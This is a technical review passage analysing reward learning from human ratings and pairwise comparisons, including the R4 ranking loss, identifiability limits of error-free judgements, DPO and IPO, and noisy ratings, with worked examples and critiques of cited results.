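Kharyal and colleagues use the midpoint claim in the second half of their Proposition 1 to argue that $r^*$ does not always minimise the cross-entropy loss. In their counterexample, $r^*$ gives every trajectory in a class the same return, slightly above the midpoint. They argue that the loss would be lower at the midpoint or at a boundary. But for the top class, moving the return back to the midpoint would raise the loss. The example also conflicts with the rescaling, which always puts the best trajectory at exactly 1.

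The conclusion is still correct, as a different example proves. Let $r^*$ give four clips rescaled returns of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1, and let the person rate the first two bad and the other two good, with the class boundary at 0.5. If the hypothesis class also contains a function that gives the clips 0, 0, 1 and 1, that function has a lower loss for every $k$, so $r^*$ is not a minimiser. Kharyal and colleagues' complaint that the loss suppresses differences within a class is also still correct, except that the loss pushes returns in the outer classes towards the ends of the scale.

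The loss can even prefer a function that contradicts the ratings. Suppose there are five bad clips and five good ones, and the hypothesis class contains just two functions:

| | Bad clips | Good clips | Loss at $k=30$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r^*$ | 0, 0.49, 0.49, 0.49, 0.49 | 0.51, 0.51, 0.51, 0.51, 1 | 4.43 |
| Alternative | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.51 | 0.49, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.71 |

The alternative puts a bad clip above a good one. The learner still chooses it over $r^*$ because it separates the other eight clips so clearly, while $r^*$ gets every clip right but only by a narrow margin. The learner makes this mistake even though all four claims in the assumption hold.

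Rescaling is part of the cause, because it prevents the narrow gaps in $r^*$ from being widened by multiplying every reward by a large number. Without rescaling, however, the loss can have no minimiser. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train reward models for language on graded comparisons such as "slightly better", and learn the thresholds together with the rewards. They prove that if some solution puts every example in the right range, multiplying its rewards and thresholds by any number above 1 lowers the loss further. The loss approaches zero as the multiplier grows but never reaches it. They add a penalty on large thresholds, which gives a finite solution, but one that depends on the size of the penalty.

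### Soft ranks and the ranking loss

R4, short for Ranked Return Regression for RL, avoids both problems by looking at order alone. The learner draws one trajectory from each rating class, predicts their returns, and ranks these from 0 for the lowest to $n-1$ for the highest. Since each class supplies one trajectory, the ratings are also the numbers from 0 to $n-1$. The ranking mean squared error compares the two lists:

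$$\mathcal L_{\text{rMSE}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\big(\hat R(\tau_i)-c(\tau_i)\big)^2$$

Here $\hat R(\tau_i)$ is the predicted rank. If the ratings are $[1,2,0]$ and the predicted ranks are $[0,2,1]$, the model has swapped the bad clip and the neutral one, and the loss is $\tfrac13(1+0+1)=\tfrac23$. A complete reversal would give a loss of $\tfrac83$.

Ordinary ranks don't work for training a neural network because they change only when two returns cross, so the gradient used to adjust the network's parameters is zero almost everywhere. R4 instead uses the soft ranks that Blondel, Teboul and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking*. Each possible ordering of the ranks is a point in $n$-dimensional space, and these points are the corners of a solid shape. The method divides the returns by a smoothing strength $\lambda$. In its quadratic version, the soft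 ranks are the point of the shape nearest to the scaled returns.

For returns of 1.0, 1.4 and 4.0 with $\lambda=1$, the soft ranks are 0.3, 0.7 and 2. Raising the middle return to 1.5 changes them to 0.25, 0.75 and 2, so the learner has a gradient to follow. Blondel and colleagues prove that soft and hard ranks are equal when neighbouring returns are all at least $\lambda$ apart. Kharyal and colleagues' Assumption 3, that the routine returns hard ranks, relies on this condition.

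The theorems rely on soft ranks equalling hard ranks, but soft ranks are then just as flat as hard ranks. If the returns are far apart and in the wrong order, the loss is positive but its gradient is zero, so training has no signal to correct them. The theorems describe where the loss is lowest but don't show that training gets there. Kharyal and colleagues tested this on a simulated double pendulum, where 83% of runs with $\lambda$ between 0.065 and 1 learned a successful policy.

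### The proofs, with each assumption marked

$r^*$ is always a minimiser of the ranking loss (Proposition 1, first half). Assumption 1 is that the person has a reward function and rates without error, and Assumption 2 is realisability.

1. Take any two trajectories with different ratings. By Assumption 1, each class covers its own range of returns and the person makes no errors, so the trajectory with the higher rating has the higher $G^*$. Determinism matters here, because a random return could put either one ahead.
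2. Draw one trajectory from each class. Sorting the draw by $G^*$ gives the same order as sorting it by rating, so each trajectory's rank under $r^*$ equals its rating.
3. By Assumption 3, the routine returns those ranks exactly. Every term in the loss is zero, for this draw and every other.
4. A sum of squares cannot be negative, so no function has a lower loss. By Assumption 2, $r^*$ is one of the functions the learner can choose, so it is a minimiser.

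Theorem 1 says that the minimisers are exactly the feasible set,

$$\mathcal R=\{\,r\in\mathcal H:\ c(\tau_a)<c(\tau_b)\ \Rightarrow\ G_r(\tau_a)<G_r(\tau_b)\,\}$$

where $G_r$ is the return under $r$ and the condition applies to every pair in the data. One direction is quick. If $r$ is feasible, steps 2 to 4 apply to it in place of $r^*$, using only Assumption 3 and the fact that $r$ is in the class.

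For the other direction, suppose $r$ is a minimiser. Under Assumptions 1 and 2, the lowest possible loss is zero (Proposition 1), so $r$ has zero loss on every draw and each predicted rank equals the rating. By Assumption 3, the predicted ranks are the true ranks of the predicted returns, so the returns in each draw are in the right order. Any two trajectories with different ratings appear together in some draw, so $r$ orders all such pairs correctly and is feasible.

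The proof also needs a rule for ties, which Kharyal and colleagues do not state. If the routine broke ties at random, a function that gave every trajectory the same return could reach zero loss by chance. Soft ranks avoid this because equal returns get equal soft ranks.

Theorem 1 uses Assumptions 1 and 2 only to show that some function in the class has zero loss. A learner that reaches zero loss on every draw has therefore found a feasible function, whether or not $r^*$ exists. But zero loss is no evidence that $r^*$ exists, because a large enough network can often fit the ratings of a person with no fixed reward function, as long as each trajectory has one rating.

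Theorem 2 replaces Assumption 3 with a tolerance. Every soft rank may differ from the hard rank by up to $\epsilon$, where

$$0\le\epsilon<\frac{\sqrt{2n}-2}{n-2},\qquad n>2$$

The feasible functions are then exactly those with a loss of at most $\epsilon^2$. If $r$ is feasible, each soft rank differs from its rating by at most $\epsilon$, so the average squared error is at most $\epsilon^2$. If $r$ orders the trajectories incorrectly, at least two of them have the wrong hard rank, and their soft ranks each differ from their ratings by at least $1-\epsilon$. The loss is then at least $2(1-\epsilon)^2/n$, which exceeds $\epsilon^2$ because of the limit on $\epsilon$.

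The limit is about 0.45 for three classes, 0.37 for six and 0.29 for twelve. In the earlier example, the soft ranks of 0.3, 0.7 and 2 are off by at most 0.3, so the threshold is 0.09. The loss is 0.06 if the ratings agree with the order of the returns, and 0.33 if they reverse the two close clips.

This theorem requires the threshold to hold for each draw separately, but training minimises an average over many draws. A function that misorders one pair in a large dataset goes wrong on so few draws that its average loss may still be below $\epsilon^2$. The theorem also requires the returns to be far enough apart. Multiplying every reward by 0.001 leaves a feasible function feasible, but it brings the soft ranks so close together that their error exceeds the tolerance.

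### What "complete and minimal" means

Kharyal and colleagues describe the solution set of their loss as "complete and minimal", meaning that it includes every feasible function and nothing else. They correctly add that no other objective could shrink the set without further assumptions. But any loss that is zero exactly when the order is right also has a complete and minimal solution set. For example, Theorem 1 would hold for a loss that counts the pairs in the wrong order, and the proof would be even shorter. R4's practical advantages are that it provides gradients and needs no class boundaries.

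Nor does the theorem say that the feasible set is small. Suppose the robot's return depends on two things, the number of cups of coffee it delivers and the number of times it spills. Write these as $\varphi=(\text{cups},\text{spills})$ and let the return be $w\cdot\varphi$, with true weights $w^*=(1,-0.5)$. The person rates three runs without error:

| Run $(\text{cups},\text{spills})$ | Rating | Return under $w^*=(1,-0.5)$ | Return under $w=(1,0.9)$ |
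|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0 | 0 | 2.8 |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| (4, 1) | 2 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| (3, 0) | not rated | 3 | 3 |
| (2, 5) | not rated | −0.5 | 6.5 |

Both sets of weights rank the rated runs correctly, so both are feasible. But among the unrated runs, the true weights rank three cups without a spill above two cups with five spills, and $w=(1,0.9)$ reverses that order. A policy trained on $w=(1,0.9)$ would learn to spill coffee.

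The ratings fit any reward function whose weight on cups is positive and larger than its weight on spills. If the weight on cups is fixed at 1, the weight on spills can be any number below 1, and every value between 0.2 and 1 gets the unrated pair wrong. Better optimisation can't help, because all these functions have zero ranking loss under hard ranks, but rating one more clip could. If the person also gave the run (2, 5) a rating of 0, it would have to score below (2, 1), so the weight on spills would have to be negative.

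The cross-entropy loss does differ between the two: at $k=30$ it is about 0.02 for $w^*$ and 1.05 for $w$. It is lowest when the weight on spills is −1, which spaces the three rated runs evenly. That weight happens to be closer to the truth here. But it comes from the loss formula and isn't supported by the ratings, because a person who liked spills, with weights of $(1,0.9)$, would have given the same three ratings, and the loss would still be lowest at −1.

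### Experiments with simulated ratings

With simulated ratings Assumption 1 holds by design, so these experiments test the loss and the training procedure.

White and colleagues had a simulated teacher rate clips using evenly spaced thresholds on the true return. They collected 1,000 ratings for a two-legged walker and 2,000 for a four-legged robot, ran each setting ten times, and tested learning from ratings against learning from error-free comparisons. Ratings gave better results for the walker with five or six classes, and for the four-legged robot with two or three. White and colleagues suspect that their choice of thresholds explains why the four-legged robot did worse with more classes.

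Kharyal and colleagues ran a more controlled test of the loss itself. They trained an agent on the true reward, saved its trajectories, sorted them into four or six classes by return, and sampled equally from each class. They fitted one reward model with each loss under otherwise identical conditions, then trained a new agent on each model and scored it by the true reward. They repeated this five times per task and measured learning speed by the area under the curve of performance over training.

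| Task | Final return, R4 | Final return, cross-entropy | $p$, final return | $p$, learning speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (robot arm) | −19.9 | −39.1 | 0.040 | 0.053 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 9,212 | 8,486 | 0.311 | 0.002 |
| Half cheetah | 3,638 | 1,746 | 0.067 | 0.015 |

R4 had the better average on both measures in all three tasks. In each task, one of the two differences is significant at the 5% level. Kharyal and colleagues state that $p<0.03$ in every task, but they list 0.040 for Reacher. With five runs per method and two measures per task, these results are moderate evidence that the ranking loss works better. In a separate test on Reacher, R4's performance stayed steady as the number of classes changed, while performance with the cross-entropy loss did not.

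Further experiments compared R4 with the cross-entropy method and three methods that learn from comparisons (PEBBLE, SURF and QPA) on six tasks where the agent gathers new ratings as it learns. These experiments are a weaker test of the loss, because R4 also had its own schedule for requesting ratings, its own way of choosing clips, and classes that merged during training. Removing the first two made little difference in two of three tasks, and giving the other methods R4's schedule did not improve their results.

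Kharyal and colleagues report that R4 learned significantly faster than all four rivals in three of the six tasks, but their $p$-values meet their corrected threshold of 0.0125 in only one, where a humanoid learns to stand. They also report significantly higher final returns in four tasks, which matches their listed $p$-values. But those values look too small for five runs. On the walking task, R4 scored 737 and QPA 627, with standard deviations of 173 and 199. With five results per method, that gives a $p$-value of roughly 0.4, but the listed value is 0.005. That value and the other final-return $p$-values large enough to check are consistent with about 50 results per method, so the test probably counted several results from the same run as independent. R4's averages are still well ahead in most tasks, but the evidence is weaker than the $p$-values suggest.

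The learned rewards were far from perfect, even with error-free ratings. Kharyal and colleagues measured them with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. The coefficient compares how two reward functions order pairs of trajectories, and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. R4 scored 0.72 for the walker, 0.63 for the humanoid and 0.60 for the cheetah. Without ties, a score of 0.60 means the two functions disagree on one pair in five. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because ratings don't determine the order of trajectories within each class.

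On the cheetah task, PEBBLE's reward function scored much higher than R4's at ordering pairs correctly (0.88), but the agent trained on it reached a return of only 464, compared with 748 for R4.

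## What error-free judgements cannot reveal

A reward function can order every pair of trajectories correctly and still lead to a bad policy, because the order doesn't determine how far apart the returns are.

Suppose one person's true returns for three trajectories are 0, 1 and 3, and another person's are 0, 2.9 and 3. Both give the same answer to every comparison. They can also give the same ratings, since their rating thresholds may differ and neither person states them. Asking again doesn't help, because a person who never errs repeats the same answer. Their judgements give ordinal information, which is about which return is higher. Cardinal information would also show that the middle return is a third of the way from the lowest to the highest for one person and close to the highest for the other.

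### Certain outcomes and gambles

If each option leads to one known trajectory and the person has ranked them all, the learner needs only the ranking. It picks the top option, regardless of the size of the differences in reward.

The sizes of the differences between returns start to matter when an action can lead to several trajectories, because expected return is an average. Suppose a robot can carry coffee the long way, which is slow but always works, or take a shortcut that is fast but sometimes spills coffee on a laptop. Nearly everyone would rank fast delivery above slow delivery, and slow delivery above a spill. That ranking doesn't show how much risk of a spill is worth accepting for a faster delivery.

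Lemma 3 of Wang and colleagues makes this precise. Call the three outcomes $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, from best to worst. The shortcut leads to $s_1$ or $s_3$ with equal probability, and the long way always leads to $s_2$. The person always prefers the better outcome, and two reward functions fit every answer:

| Rewards for $s_1, s_2, s_3$ | Expected reward, shortcut | Reward, long way | Better choice |
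|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0, −1 | −0.25 | 0 | Long way |
| 1, 0, −0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | Shortcut |

The learner in this example knows the transition probabilities and the answer to every comparison of outcomes, so neither more data nor a better algorithm would help. The shortcut is worth taking when its chance of success exceeds

$$\frac{r(s_2)-r(s_3)}{r(s_1)-r(s_3)}$$

This threshold is 2/3 for the first reward function and 1/3 for the second. It can be anywhere between 0 and 1 for other reward functions with the same order.

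An order alone is enough to settle some gambles. If the shortcut's worst outcome were $s_2$ instead of $s_3$, the shortcut would beat the long way under every reward function that fits the order. The learner needs cardinal information only when a gamble risks something worse for a chance of something better.

### Clips that are shorter than the decision

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) ask when comparisons contain enough information to find the best policy. They call a preference model identifiable if unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of clips always lead to a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. They prove that a model of error-free comparisons by return is not identifiable, and give two examples.

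One example has the same structure as the coffee problem. A safe action earns 0, and a risky one either wins some amount or loses 10, with equal probability. The risk is worth taking if the win is 11 but not if it is 9, even though the person ranks the outcomes identically in both cases.

The other involves no chance. Suppose a robot can leave a building directly in one step, with a reward of −10, or by a two-step detour, with a reward of −4 per step. The detour is better because its total reward is −8. If each detour step earned −6 instead, the total would be −12 and the direct exit would be better. Someone who sees only one-step clips would prefer a detour step to the direct exit in both cases. A preference order is therefore enough for choosing between outcomes that involve no chance only if the person has compared complete options.

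### What sums reveal about gaps

Because returns are discounted sums of rewards, an ordering of returns sometimes gives cardinal information about the rewards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with one state and two actions, where the small action earns 1 and the large one earns $1+\gamma$. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$, one large action has the same return as two small ones in a row. A person who judges them equal reveals that the large reward is 1.9 times the small one.

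Even without an exact tie, the person's answers can bound the ratio. If they prefer one large action to two small ones, but prefer three small ones to one large one, the ratio lies between 1.9 and 2.71.

How much this helps depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues also describe an environment where a single transition earns a positive reward and everything afterwards earns 0, so any positive value for that reward fits the comparisons. In Lemma 3, each trajectory ends in a different outcome, so there are no sums to exploit.

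### Why random choices reveal more

A person who sometimes errs can reveal more than one who never does. Under the Bradley–Terry model, errors become rarer as the gap widens, so the error rate measures the gap. Solving the model's formula for the difference in return gives

$$G^*(\tau_1)-G^*(\tau_2)=\log\frac{P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)}{1-P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)}$$

If a person chooses the better trajectory 71% of the time, the formula gives a reward gap of about 0.9. If they choose it every time, the formula gives an infinite gap.

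When a trajectory's reward is uncertain, Wang and colleagues' algorithm has the person compare that trajectory with a fixed reference many times. It then averages the answers and uses the known link function to convert the average into a reward gap between the two.

Skalse and colleagues work out which reward functions remain possible with unlimited data from each source. They leave out transitions that cannot occur, since no judgement can depend on them.

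| What the learner observes | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| Random comparisons of clips, known logistic link | Nothing |
| Random comparisons of full trajectories, known logistic link | Shaping |
| Error-free comparisons of clips | The scale, and in some environments everything except the order and sign of the rewards |
| Error-free comparisons of full trajectories | Shaping, the scale and in some environments more |
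| Error-free choices between gambles over full trajectories | Shaping and the scale |

Shaping here means adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function that has the same value in every starting state. Over a full trajectory, these additions cancel except for a constant that is the same for every trajectory. Neither shaping nor scale changes the best policy, so every source in the table that leaves only those two undetermined is enough to find it. Skalse and colleagues identify error-free comparisons as insufficient when the environment is random.

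They also warn that the results for random comparisons depend heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. Estimating the gap in returns for one pair with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 400 answers if the returns are equal, 15,000 if they differ by 5, and 2.2 million if they differ by 10. A reward model needs fewer answers per pair because different pairs share its parameters, but a nearly error-free person still makes too few mistakes to measure. In the guarantee of Wang and colleagues, the number of questions grows with $1/\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the link function.

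A known link also doesn't reveal the reward's zero point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to one prompt leaves every Bradley–Terry probability unchanged. This is harmless when a language model only has to choose among responses to that prompt, but it matters for the robot leaving the building. Random choices between one-step clips would reveal that a detour step is 6 better than the direct exit, which fits the true rewards of −4 and −10, but also −9 and −15. Under the true rewards, the two-step detour totals −8 and is better than the direct exit. Under the second pair it totals −18, so the direct exit is better.

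Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by including comparisons with an empty clip, whose return is zero. Knox and colleagues include clips that end early and assume zero reward afterwards. Including the early-ending clips made a large difference with 1,812 real preferences from 50 people, who judged clips of a delivery van. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best policy scores 1, a model that assumed people compare summed rewards led to a near-optimal policy with the early-ending clips and a score of −12.7 without them.

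### The price of not knowing the link function

All of this assumes that the learner knows the link function. Lemma 2 of Wang and colleagues shows what can happen otherwise, even if there are only two candidates. The person prefers $s_1$ to $s_2$ 70% of the time, $s_2$ to $s_3$ 80% of the time, and $s_1$ to $s_3$ 90.3% of the time. The logistic link fits these numbers with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. So does a link made of two straight lines, with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3:

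$$\sigma_2(x)=\begin{cases}0.5+x & 0\le x\le 0.3\\ 0.5+x-0.484\,(x-0.3) & x>0.3\end{cases}$$

Wang and colleagues print this as one formula for positive and negative differences, but it gives wrong probabilities for negative ones. Setting $\sigma_2(-x)=1-\sigma_2(x)$ corrects them.

Their example again offers a choice between a gamble on $s_1$ or $s_3$ and a certain $s_2$. They give the gamble a 0.39 chance of $s_1$ and a 0.61 chance of $s_3$, and state that the logistic rewards favour the gamble while the others favour the certain outcome. With those chances, both favour the certain outcome. Exchanging the two chances restores the disagreement:

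| Chance of $s_1$ and $s_3$ | Gamble's expected reward, logistic link | Gamble's expected reward, two-line link |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 and 0.61, as printed | −0.515 | −0.105 |
| 0.61 and 0.39, exchanged | −0.024 | +0.005 |

The certain outcome is worth 0, so the logistic rewards now favour it and the other rewards favour the gamble. This is the reverse of what Wang and colleagues state, but it proves the lemma equally well.

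The disagreement occurs only when the chance of $s_1$ is between about 0.600 and 0.621. Less similar link functions would widen this range. If the link could be any increasing curve, the three percentages would show only that the gap between $s_2$ and $s_3$ is larger than the gap between $s_1$ and $s_2$. The chance of success needed to make the gamble worthwhile could then be anywhere between 1/2 and 1.

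That is still more information than an order gives, because it also shows which gap is larger. Further outcomes would narrow the range. For example, if the person chose $s_1$ over some new outcome exactly as often as they chose that outcome over $s_2$, the new outcome's reward would have to be halfway between the other two, whatever the link function. A mistake about scale alone is harmless because it doesn't change the best policy. If the true link is $\sigma(2x)$ and the learner assumes $\sigma(x)$, every estimated gap is twice its true size, so the policy that is best under the estimated rewards is also best under the true ones.

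### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

Error-free judgements can also be enough if people judge something other than the rewards in a clip. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge regret, which is how much expected return the actions in a clip give up compared with the best available actions. They prove that comparisons by regret are identifiable with or without errors.

In their example with the risky action, a person who judges by regret prefers both risky outcomes to the safe one if the win is 11, and prefers the safe outcome to both risky ones if the win is 9. These answers reveal the better action because the person has already judged whether the gamble is worth taking and ignores how it turned out. The method therefore works only if the person can tell which action is best.

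Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that people often have false beliefs about the environment. In their example, someone wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly believes that if it leaves the grid on the left, it will reappear on the right, near the treasure. They therefore approve of moves to the left. A learner that is given the true layout, and built on the assumption that the person knows it too, infers that the left edge itself is rewarding.

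Marklund and Van Roy instead suppose that people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards plus the return they expect afterwards. They prove that under this model, error-free comparisons determine a person's preferences between gambles, even if that person's expectations are wrong. This is consistent with Lemma 3, because their theorem uses comparisons between clips of every length, without discounting. Comparing many repetitions of one step with many repetitions of another can then determine the ratio of their rewards to any precision. Few projects could collect such data, but the result shows that the limits of error-free judgements depend on which clips people compare and what they take into account.

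### Experiments with and without errors

Knox and colleagues tested summed rewards and regret as models of preference in 100 simulated delivery worlds without random transitions. Each model generated its own preferences over three-step clips, with or without errors, and a learner then fitted rewards using the version of the model with errors. Regret did better at every dataset size, and 12 of the 14 differences were significant at the 5% level. But summed rewards were often sufficient. With 3,000 comparisons, they led to a near-optimal policy in 91 worlds, compared with 96 for regret, though Knox and colleagues don't state whether the choices in this tally contained errors.

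They then added cells where the robot won or lost a stated amount with equal probability, alongside a safe cell worth 50. Each condition had ten worlds and 3,000 comparisons per world. Regret led to near-optimal policies in every world. Summed rewards had mixed results:

| Win, loss | Average | Near-optimal worlds, error-free | Near-optimal worlds, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −50 | −24.5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
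| 1,000, −50 | 475 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 100, −1 | 49.5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 100, −1,000 | −450 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Knox and colleagues present these results as support for their proof, and the error-free column fits it closely. In the first condition, the safe cell beats both outcomes of the gamble, so knowing the order of the outcomes is enough. In the third, the gamble is worth almost the same as the safe cell, so confusing them loses little reward. Error-free comparisons failed in the two conditions where the better choice depended on the size of the win or loss.

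The last column, where the possible loss was 1,000, is harder to explain. Errors seem to have made the learner succeed there, but they can't have done so by revealing the gaps. The win and the safe cell differed by about 50, and at that gap the Bradley–Terry model predicts less than one error in a billion billion comparisons, so the simulated answers about risky and safe cells were almost certainly all correct. Errors did occur between clips that differed only by a step or two of travel cost, and these may have changed how training set the other rewards. This success is therefore weak evidence that realistic amounts of error solve the problem.

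### Gaps that grow without limit

The learner in these experiments used a Bradley–Terry model even when the answers contained no errors. If the person always prefers the better of two trajectories and the learner fits a gap $g$ between them, each answer adds $-\log\sigma(g)$ to the loss. This is 0.31 for a gap of 1, 0.0067 for 5 and 0.000045 for 10. A wider gap always lowers the loss, so maximum likelihood has no finite solution. The usual guarantee that maximum likelihood recovers the true parameters, which *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) attributes to a large body of work, applies to data that follow the Bradley–Terry model, and error-free answers do not follow it.

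In practice, a penalty on large rewards or the end of training, for example, can stop the gaps from growing. The learned gaps then depend on the researchers' setup. Suppose the reward model limits the gap between $s_1$ and $s_3$ to 4. If the dataset contains nine comparisons of $s_1$ with $s_2$ for each comparison of $s_2$ with $s_3$, the loss is lowest when the rewards for $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are about 3.28, 0 and −0.72. A gamble with equal chances of $s_1$ and $s_3$ then has a higher expected reward than a certain $s_2$, by about 1.28. If the ratio of comparisons is reversed, the gamble's expected reward is lower by the same amount, even though the person's preferences are the same.

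Song and colleagues assume a bounded reward, which excludes infinite reward gaps and therefore preferences that hold with certainty. That is a reasonable assumption about people, but preferences can still look certain in a small dataset. If 80% of people prefer one response to another, three independent annotators will all choose the preferred response 51% of the time, and with only one annotator per pair, every preference looks certain.

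### What this does to the penalty

Language model training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the model's starting point. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For a given prompt, the policy with the highest reward after the penalty is

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

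where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $r(y)$ is the learned reward for response $y$. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, a paper first posted in 2023, showed that certain preferences cancel this penalty. Suppose two responses are equally likely at the start and $\beta=10$. The worse response keeps a probability of 38% if the gap in reward is 5, but only 0.7% if the gap is 50. As the gap grows towards infinity, its probability falls to zero. A larger $\beta$ only delays this.

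The problem is worse for DPO because it has no separate reward model. Azar and colleagues argue that such a model usually fits the data imperfectly, so the gaps between its rewards stay finite, which helps keep the policy near its starting point.

Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the reward with the probability that people prefer a response to one drawn at random from the comparison data. This probability cannot exceed 1, so the penalty keeps its effect. In the example with two responses, if the comparison data contain both equally often and people always prefer the same one, the policy still gives the worse response a probability of 38% with $\beta=1$ and 0.7% with $\beta=0.1$. The designer can therefore use $\beta$ to control how far the policy moves, even when people always agree.

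Later tests support part of this. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) found that DPO needed a large $\beta$ to train stably, while IPO's results varied little with $\beta$. It reports that IPO beat the starting model on unfamiliar puzzles, but also that neither method improved generalisation, so its evidence on generalisation is unclear. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) trained models on conversational preferences and found that those trained with DPO or IPO became much worse at unrelated tasks, including school mathematics. A model trained with a separate penalty for moving away from the starting model kept its performance. A bounded objective therefore prevents one kind of failure but does not ensure that the model stays close to its starting point everywhere.

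IPO doesn't recover the missing reward gaps between outcomes either. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes IPO as free of any preference model, but IPO still puts responses on a numerical scale. If $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ appear equally often in the data and the person never errs, their scores are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6. The middle outcome is then always halfway between the other two, whether the worst one is a slightly late coffee or a ruined laptop.

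To find out how bad the person considers a ruined laptop, the researcher can ask whether they would prefer a guaranteed slow delivery or a gamble with equal chances of a fast delivery or a ruined laptop. An error-free answer decides between the two reward functions in Lemma 3. Each later question can change the odds to halve the remaining range, so seven questions locate the highest risk the person would accept to within one percentage point. This method assumes that the person judges gambles by their expected return, which is a stronger assumption than ranking outcomes without error.

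## What to do when human judgements are noisy

If a person rates a clip 1 on Monday and 2 on Tuesday, the feasible set of reward functions is empty. Every clip rated 1 must have a lower return than every clip rated 2, so this clip would need a lower return than itself. A larger hypothesis class doesn't help, because any deterministic reward function gives the clip exactly one return. R4's noise-free theorems therefore don't apply to these ratings.

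Errors on clips that the person rates only once are harder to notice. For example, the coffee robot's return is its number of cups minus half its number of spills. Suppose the person accidentally swaps two ratings, giving the run with two cups and one spill a 0, and the run with one cup and two spills a 1. The run with four cups and one spill still gets a 2. A pair of weights fits these ratings if the weight on spills is greater than the weight on cups but less than three times that weight. The feasible set is therefore non-empty, but it excludes $r^*$, and every function in it rewards spilling. Training can reach zero loss without revealing the error.

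### What the ranking loss learns from noisy ratings

R4 can still learn from contradictory ratings, because its loss has a lowest value even if that value isn't zero. In an appendix, Kharyal and colleagues work out what the loss favours. They give each clip a true class and treat its rating $c(\tau)$ as a random draw that depends on that class. If $\mu(\tau)$ is the clip's average rating and $\hat R(\tau)$ its predicted rank, then

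$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat R(\tau)-c(\tau))^2\big]=(\hat R(\tau)-\mu(\tau))^2+\operatorname{Var}(c(\tau))$$

The variance doesn't depend on the reward model, so the loss is lowest when the predicted rank equals the average rating. Kharyal and colleagues cite their Theorem 2 to conclude that R4 learns the correct order as long as clips in a higher true class have higher average ratings.

This argument has a gap. Three clips must receive the hard ranks 0, 1 and 2, but their average ratings might be 0.3, 1.1 and 1.6, so the ranks can't equal the averages. Theorem 2 doesn't fill the gap, because it concerns functions whose loss is below a small threshold, and the variance can keep every function's loss above that threshold.

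The conclusion can be proved another way. For one group of clips,

$$\sum_i (R_i-\mu_i)^2=\sum_i R_i^2-2\sum_i R_i\mu_i+\sum_i\mu_i^2$$

The first and last sums are the same for every ordering, so the best ordering is the one that maximises $\sum_i R_i\mu_i$. By the rearrangement inequality, this ordering gives the highest rank to the clip with the highest average, the next rank to the next highest, and so on. In the example, the correct order has a total squared error of 0.26, and swapping the top two clips raises it to 1.26. So if the averages keep the true order, $r^*$ minimises the expected loss for every such group.

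Both versions of the argument fix a group of clips and let their ratings vary. Training works the other way round, because R4 builds each draw by taking one clip from each observed class. Kharyal and colleagues say that they ignore this, but it can change the answer. Suppose a person rates 410 clips as follows:

| True class | Rated 0 | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad (100 clips) | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0.2 |
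| Neutral (300 clips) | 90 | 210 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Good (10 clips) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 |

The averages are in the right order. But half of the clips rated 2 are bad, and half of those rated 0 are neutral, so a draw often contains a bad clip with the top rating. If the reward model gives all clips in a true class the same return, and tied clips share a rank, the correct order has an average loss of 0.88. Putting neutral clips below bad ones lowers the loss to 0.54. Rare classes cause this problem because R4 samples them as often as common ones. In the human study of R4, some participants put only one clip in a class. Such a clip appears in every draw, even if the participant put it there by mistake.

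### When the averages are in the wrong order

Uneven errors can break the condition on the averages. Suppose a robot fetches the cup so quickly that the viewer often misses the grasp. The viewer rates this excellent clip 2 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.8. A mediocre clip that always gets a 1 has a higher average, so the loss is lower when the learner ranks it above the excellent one. More ratings of the same kind increase the learner's confidence in the wrong order.

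Kharyal and colleagues tested R4 with a milder kind of error. On the double pendulum task, they picked a percentage of the clips at random and moved each one up or down by one class with equal probability. This leaves the average unchanged for classes in the middle of the scale and, even if the moves stop at the ends, shifts the averages there by at most half a class. The averages therefore keep the true order however many clips they move. R4 did about as well with 80% of the clips selected as the cross-entropy method did with 10%. This is good evidence that R4 tolerates small, balanced errors, but the test did not include errors like the missed grasp.

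### Flipped comparisons

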